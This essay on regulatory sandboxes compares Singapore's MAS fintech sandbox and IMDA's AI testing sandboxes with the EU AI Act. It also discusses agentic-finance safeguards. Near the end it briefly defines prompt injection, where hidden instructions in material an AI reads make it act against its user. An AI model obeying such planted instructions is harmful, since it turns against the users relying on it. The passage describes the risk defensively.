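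The American law professor Hilary Allen is a leading critic of sandboxes. Allen's 2025 article *Regulatory Sandboxes* mentions Singapore in only one line, noting that sandbox operators in "jurisdictions like the United Kingdom and Singapore" have considered financial uses of AI. None of these accounts compares MAS's rules with the AI Act's. The argument over whether AI regulators should copy the financial model relies mainly on evidence from outside Singapore.

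### The case for copying the financial model

Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor, argued for AI sandboxes in a May 2023 blog post, *Why We Need a Regulatory Sandbox for AI*, which Allen quotes at length. Ringe wrote that sandboxes give new businesses more legal certainty, help them reach the market sooner, and let regulators respond to new technology faster than legislators can. The AI Act was still under negotiation, but he thought it was already partly outdated because the Commission had conceived it before ChatGPT. He also argued that testing in a controlled setting could catch risks to consumers early, while regulators and firms learned from each other.

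Some evidence supports the commercial part of this argument. Economists from the Bank for International Settlements found that the FCA sandbox helped young firms raise capital, though they could not rule out that investors treated admission as a stamp of approval. Ringe's point about speed seems to fit MAS better than the EU. MAS can change its own requirements when a test shows they work badly. An authority running an AI sandbox can report a problem with the AI Act, but amending the Act requires the Parliament and the Council.

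The OECD's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) counted about 100 sandbox initiatives worldwide. According to Ahern, the OECD expected that an AI sandbox might waive legal provisions, as financial ones do. The report also said that regulators would need technical expertise and would have to cooperate with competition, intellectual property, standards and data protection bodies, and with other countries. This makes an AI sandbox harder to run than MAS's, where one regulator can decide most questions. A hiring tool, for instance, may raise questions of privacy, discrimination and employment law at once.

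### The case against

Allen's first objection is that firms volunteer for sandboxes, so regulators learn nothing there about firms that designed their products to comply from the start, or about firms that claim the law doesn't apply to them. Regulators then choose among the volunteers, often without clear criteria. Spain partly addressed this by picking systems from a range of sectors, including biometrics, employment and critical infrastructure. But it could choose only from those that applied, and a sandbox is a poor guide to what the rest of the industry is doing.

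Allen also warns of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to put the industry's interests ahead of the public's. Officials who select a firm and get most of their information from it may adopt its views and want it to succeed. The danger is greater when the technology is complex and the regulator has few experts of its own. MAS is exposed to this because it is both promoter and supervisor. The AI Act offers some protection because other regulators take part in the supervision and an exit report does not bind the independent certifiers, but most high-risk systems never go to those certifiers. Ahern also expects countries to compete for AI firms, and firms to pick the sandbox that seems easiest.

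Allen's broadest objection is that sandboxes put innovation above protection. Allen argues that regulators remove safeguards because they assume new products will benefit the public, when the clearest benefits go to the firms. Part of the case against AI is out of date because it relies on the failings of 2024 models, such as one that miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Allen's point about money holds up better, since AI already attracts enormous investment and it is hard to argue that the industry needs looser rules to get started.

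This objection applies more to MAS than to the EU, whose sandboxes leave most protections in place. MAS could answer that it caps what customers can lose. That is a fair reply about financial losses but a weaker one about discrimination or privacy. Ahern has nearly the opposite worry about the EU's sandboxes, that firms will see too little reason to join. They would have to show regulators their trade secrets and mistakes, and would leave without a certificate. Large companies may prefer to pay for legal advice. Spain received 44 applications for 12 places, which suggests some demand, at least for a first pilot.

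Resources are a further problem. In a 2019 study by a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre, almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needed. The study concluded that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised without a live test. Allen takes this as a reason to offer guidance without exemptions. The AI Act comes fairly close to that approach, although its sandboxes will still need staff who understand both the technology and fundamental rights.

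### When firms cannot graduate

In *Sandbox Fictions* (2025), the law professor Douglas Sarro studied crypto trading platforms that Canada's provincial securities regulators had admitted to their sandboxes. As Allen recounts, the platforms still could not comply with the law when the time came to leave. Enforcing it would in practice have shut them down, so the regulators made their exemptions permanent and kept supervising them under sandbox terms long after their nominal exit. Sarro also found that the regulators tended to act on risks only when these resembled familiar ones from the securities business, or after consumers had suffered serious harm.

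MAS guards against this by requiring firms to comply fully when they leave the sandbox, and most of the firms it accepted did obtain licences. But MAS can extend a test indefinitely, so a firm with many customers could put the same pressure on it. The EU's sandboxes offer fewer exemptions that could be extended. Their real-world tests also last a year at most, and the provider must then comply before it can launch.

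### Testing across borders

Many AI firms want to sell in several countries, and the AI Act allows member states to run joint sandboxes. The main precedent for joint sandboxes is discouraging. In October 2020 GFIN, the network of financial regulators, invited firms to test products in several countries at once. Twenty-three regulators took part and 38 firms applied. Each firm had to meet the entry criteria of every country it chose. Nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. By 2025 GFIN had not run a second round.

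The EU has an advantage here because its members share the AI Act and much of their data protection law, while GFIN's regulators each applied their own rules. EU regulators would still have to coordinate, however. In GFIN's trial, the lead regulators used a lot of staff time handling queries from all 38 applicants and from the other regulators. As of June 2025, Ahern had found no sign that any member states were planning a joint AI sandbox.

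## Asian legal scholarship and Singapore's own AI sandboxes

Legal scholars in Singapore have studied MAS's sandbox more closely than European writers on AI have, but mostly as a way of regulating fintech. Buckley and colleagues (2020), in *Building Fintech Ecosystems*, counted more than fifty jurisdictions that had introduced financial sandboxes, with Singapore among the early followers of Britain.

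### Two studies of the fintech scheme

Christopher Chen, of Singapore Management University's law school, asked whether sandboxes achieve enough to justify treating some firms differently from others. *Rethinking the regulatory sandbox for financial innovation* (Chen, 2020) examined the activities, services and later regulatory status of the firms that British and Singaporean regulators admitted between 2016 and 2018. Chen thought it was still unclear whether sandboxes could promote innovation, improve competition and widen access to finance.

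Regulatory status is a sensible measure because it shows whether a firm went from testing to a licence, but it doesn't show whether customers benefited. The Singaporean sample must also have been small, since MAS's sandbox had only three graduates by July 2019.

Lin's 2019 article, which draws on earlier work by Chen, addresses the broader question of how Singapore built a fintech industry so quickly and what other countries could learn from it. Lin interviewed MAS officials, founders and investors, and examined the sandbox together with Singapore's new payments law and its guidance on digital tokens. Lin reached a favourable verdict but warned that much depended on local circumstances. Most of what Lin reports about MAS's inner workings comes from MAS itself, and only a handful of founders and investors gave interviews, so the article is better evidence of what MAS was trying to do than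 of how well it succeeded.

Lin noted that MAS generally has no power to interpret legislation, except in securities law, so a firm unsure whether a rule covers its product may have to wait for a court to decide. If MAS exempts the firm from the rule, the firm no longer needs an answer. The Securities and Futures Act, for instance, lets MAS exempt any person or transaction from any of its provisions. Lin concluded that a country may not need a sandbox if its regulator can interpret the law and the law is reasonably clear.

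About a third of the firms that had applied by October 2018 went ahead without a sandbox, so an informal view from MAS may have been enough for some of them. An authority running a sandbox under the EU AI Act can also advise a firm and refrain from fining it, but it has no general power to exempt the firm from a duty whose meaning is unclear.

### What another regulator could copy

Lin gives much of the credit to how MAS organises its work. A committee of its top managers, chaired by the managing director, meets monthly to weigh supervision against development. Senior staff took basic Python programming classes. Under a "no wrong door" policy, an official who receives a firm's question must make sure the firm gets an answer, usually within seven working days, even if the question belongs to another agency.

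Any regulator could copy these habits without a new law. The "no wrong door" policy might be more useful for AI than for fintech, because a firm may not know which of several regulators to ask. An answer would probably take longer than seven days, since the agencies would have to agree on it. Close contact with firms also risks the regulatory capture that Hilary Allen describes.

MAS's broad powers are harder to copy, because another country would have to pass legislation to create a similar regulator. An AI regulator would also need the consent of other agencies before it could promise a firm anything about the laws those agencies enforce.

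Other countries cannot copy Singapore's size. Lin called it "a small yet wealthy city-state" and noted that many governments cannot afford officials who understand both law and technology. MAS also accepted only 19 firms in nine years, so it could negotiate separate terms with each. An AI authority in a large country might get hundreds of applications, and would need either far more staff or preset terms like those of Sandbox Express.

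### The thinner literature on AI

Little Asian legal writing extends MAS's model to AI. The closest example is *AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), a set of lecture slides by Nydia Remolina, also of Singapore Management University. Remolina sorts the ways of governing AI into guidance, hard regulation such as the EU AI Act, and "adaptive approaches", which include sandboxes, metrics and certification. Remolina presents Singapore as a model of AI governance in general, and most of the material on Singapore covers voluntary frameworks and testing tools.

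On one slide, Remolina quantifies what financial sandboxes have contributed, counting 7 of the 153 firms in the FCA's seven cohorts (about 4.5%) and none at MAS before 2018, but doesn't define which firms count. They can hardly be all firms using AI, because Kristal Advisors was testing its learning software with MAS in August 2017. The next slide covers discrimination in AI credit scoring, so Remolina was probably counting firms that scored credit. If so, financial regulators have learned little from their sandboxes about a use of AI that the EU treats as high-risk.

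The credit-scoring slide also explains why such discrimination is hard to remove. A lender can delete gender from its data, but education and income correlate with gender, so the model can still treat men and women differently. Also deleting those variables did not solve the problem. Somebody therefore has to measure whether the model's decisions are fair, and Remolina points to Veritas, a project in which MAS and financial institutions built an open-source toolkit that automates these measurements. A regulator elsewhere could adopt a similar tool without setting up a sandbox, and would probably learn more about unfair refusals from it than from a live test on a few hundred borrowers.

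Remolina also draws lessons from Singapore for auditing in *AI governance and algorithmic auditing in financial institutions*, which argues that audits should cover how people use and interpret a model's outputs as well as the model itself. As early as November 2021, a Singapore think tank invited a MAS fintech official and several executives to discuss sandboxes beyond finance, according to the Institute of Policy Studies' *Using Regulatory Sandboxes for an Innovation-Led Economy* (2022).

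### IMDA's testing sandboxes

Singapore's government launched the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox on 31 October 2023 for systems that produce text, images and other content. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and telecoms and oversees AI governance in the private sector, runs the sandbox with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation.

This is a testing sandbox, which offers tools, data or expert help for testing AI but no relief from legal rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* describes how companies that develop models, companies that build products on them and outside testers assess the products together. They use an Evaluation Catalogue, which collects common technical testing tools and recommends a minimum set of tests. The aim is to agree on standard ways of evaluating generative AI.

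IMDA's *List of Participants in Sandbox*, an undated annex that appears to belong to this programme, has 16 names. They include model developers such as Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, the bank OCBC, the telecoms company Singtel, and auditing and testing firms such as Deloitte, EY and TÜV SÜD. These companies are very different from the start-ups that went to MAS. Most could pay for their own tests, but none could set a common standard alone. Developers that help choose the tests for their own products have an obvious conflict of interest. Including outside testers reduces that conflict, although they may later sell the same tests.

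Regulatory relief has little role in Singapore's AI sandboxes because the country has no general AI statute from which to exempt firms. Exemptions are useful where existing laws prevent firms from experimenting, as the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG) explains. A company that wants to launch a customer-service chatbot in Singapore needs no permission from an AI regulator, so IMDA has no AI licence to waive. Utah's AI office, by contrast, can exempt firms from state laws and cap their fines.

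Other laws still apply to the chatbot. If it used personal data, data protection law would apply, and IMDA and the privacy regulator run a separate data sandbox. If it gave investment advice, the company might need a licence from MAS. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found it unclear whether participants in Singapore's AI sandboxes could get any regulatory relief, and noted that Singapore attracts them with grants and access to AI systems instead. For example, a 2024 sandbox helped local companies try generative AI in marketing, sales and customer service.

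Singapore's fintech and AI sandboxes address different kinds of uncertainty. In 2016 MAS knew what made an insurance broker sound but could not be sure that a new firm met that standard. In 2023 there was no settled way to tell whether a generative AI product was sound, and an exemption from regulation would not have helped anyone find out.

The success of IMDA's programme is hard to judge. The Future of Privacy Forum and IAPP describe its purpose and method but give no test results, such as which products failed or whether two testers reached the same verdict. In July 2025 Singapore announced a successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The risks it addresses include data leaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads to make it act against its user's wishes.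 The Future of Privacy Forum gives no participants or findings for this sandbox.

### MAS writes down what it expects

Financial firms now have more specific expectations to meet. MAS opened a consultation on AI guidelines on 13 November 2025, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025), and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) summarised what MAS expects institutions to do:

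- oversee AI risks, with clear accountability
- identify, assess and manage those risks throughout an AI system's life
- manage the risks of AI from third parties
- apply the guidelines in proportion to the risk

Financial institutions have generous deadlines for meeting the guidelines. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reported that they should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. The consultation paper covered, in order, oversight, risk management systems, controls over the life of an AI system, and the skills and capacity to use AI. If the final text keeps that order, the later date applies to the controls and to skills and capacity.

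Financial institutions are accountable for AI in the services they deliver even if another company developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The guidelines therefore cover AI that a sandbox for unlicensed firms could not. A start-up that sells credit scores to a bank may need no licence and no sandbox, but the bank is now accountable for the scores. The bank will probably ask for documentation and test results before buying, and a testing sandbox could help the start-up produce them.

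MAS could presumably also relax some of the guidelines' AI expectations for a small firm in the bespoke sandbox. Few firms are likely to ask for this, because institutions can already adjust the expectations to the nature and scale of their AI use.

MAS has said less about agents, and plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. In July 2026 it published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework covering what an agent has authority to do, how a system checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out, and which records the firm keeps in case something goes wrong. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stressed that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

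### The Agentic Money Sandbox

At the Singapore FinTech Festival on 18 November 2026, Gan Kim Yong announced three national AI missions for finance: preventing financial crime, improving lending to small businesses, and making transactions by AI agents safe (*Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, 2026). Plans for the third include an Agentic Money Sandbox, where financial institutions will test how agents can make transactions with digital money "within defined limits and safeguards" (Xinhua, *Singapore launches AI initiatives to strengthen financial sector*, 2026).

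The Future of Finance Institute, not MAS, will run this sandbox. The institute, which MAS announced in June 2026, is meant to speed up the adoption of AI and other new technology. Fintech News Singapore reported that its board would include MAS, large financial institutions, technology firms and academics, while MAS would continue to set policy and regulatory frameworks.

The sandbox does not appear to offer regulatory relief. Neither Xinhua nor Chiang's (2026) report on Gan's speech, *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*, mentions any. The institute does not control MAS's rules, so any exemption would have to come from MAS. Participants may not need one, because financial institutions normally hold licences already.

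| | MAS's bespoke sandbox | Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox | Agentic Money Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | MAS | IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation | Future of Finance Institute |
| Participants | Any interested firm, licensed or not | AI developers, companies using AI, outside testers | Financial institutions |
| Under test | A new financial service | Generative AI products | Transactions by AI agents |
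| Limits | Dates, customers and money, set for each firm | None reported | "Defined limits", details not reported |
| Relief | Yes, case by case | None reported | None reported |
| Exit | Full compliance, normally with a licence, or closure | None reported | None reported |

The main feature kept from 2016 is the use of limits to contain a failure, though the limits may work differently. A firm in MAS's sandbox promises to stay under its caps and reports any breach. Gan said that Singapore would test ways of embedding conditions into the transactions themselves, so that a payment that broke one might not go through.

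Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay approved suppliers up to S$5,000 a day in total. The agent would reject a fraudster's false invoice from an unapproved company, but it could still pay an approved supplier twice, because both payments meet the conditions. If 100 companies used the same agent with the same limit, one shared fault could misdirect S$500,000 in a day. A test would therefore need to cap total payments across all agents as well as payments by each one.

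Gan also said that institutions and businesses remain accountable for what agents do on their behalf, which matches the approach of the October guidelines. Chiang reported that Singapore would look for common approaches to identity, authority and accountability before wider use. These are sensible things to test, because a bank that receives a payment order from an agent must know whose agent it is and what it may spend.

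Two of the other projects use synthetic data, which imitates real records. Developers will use it to build tools against financial crime, and AI companies will use it to test lending to small businesses. Synthetic data protects customers better than any cap, but a model that does well on it may do worse on real borrowers. Five banks are already pooling real transaction data securely so that AI models can look for patterns that no single bank could see.

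The bespoke sandbox remained open to start-ups in 2026, according to the lawyers Pereire and Lin (2026) in *Fintech 2026*. An unlicensed start-up that wanted its AI agents to move customers' money would probably still have to use it.
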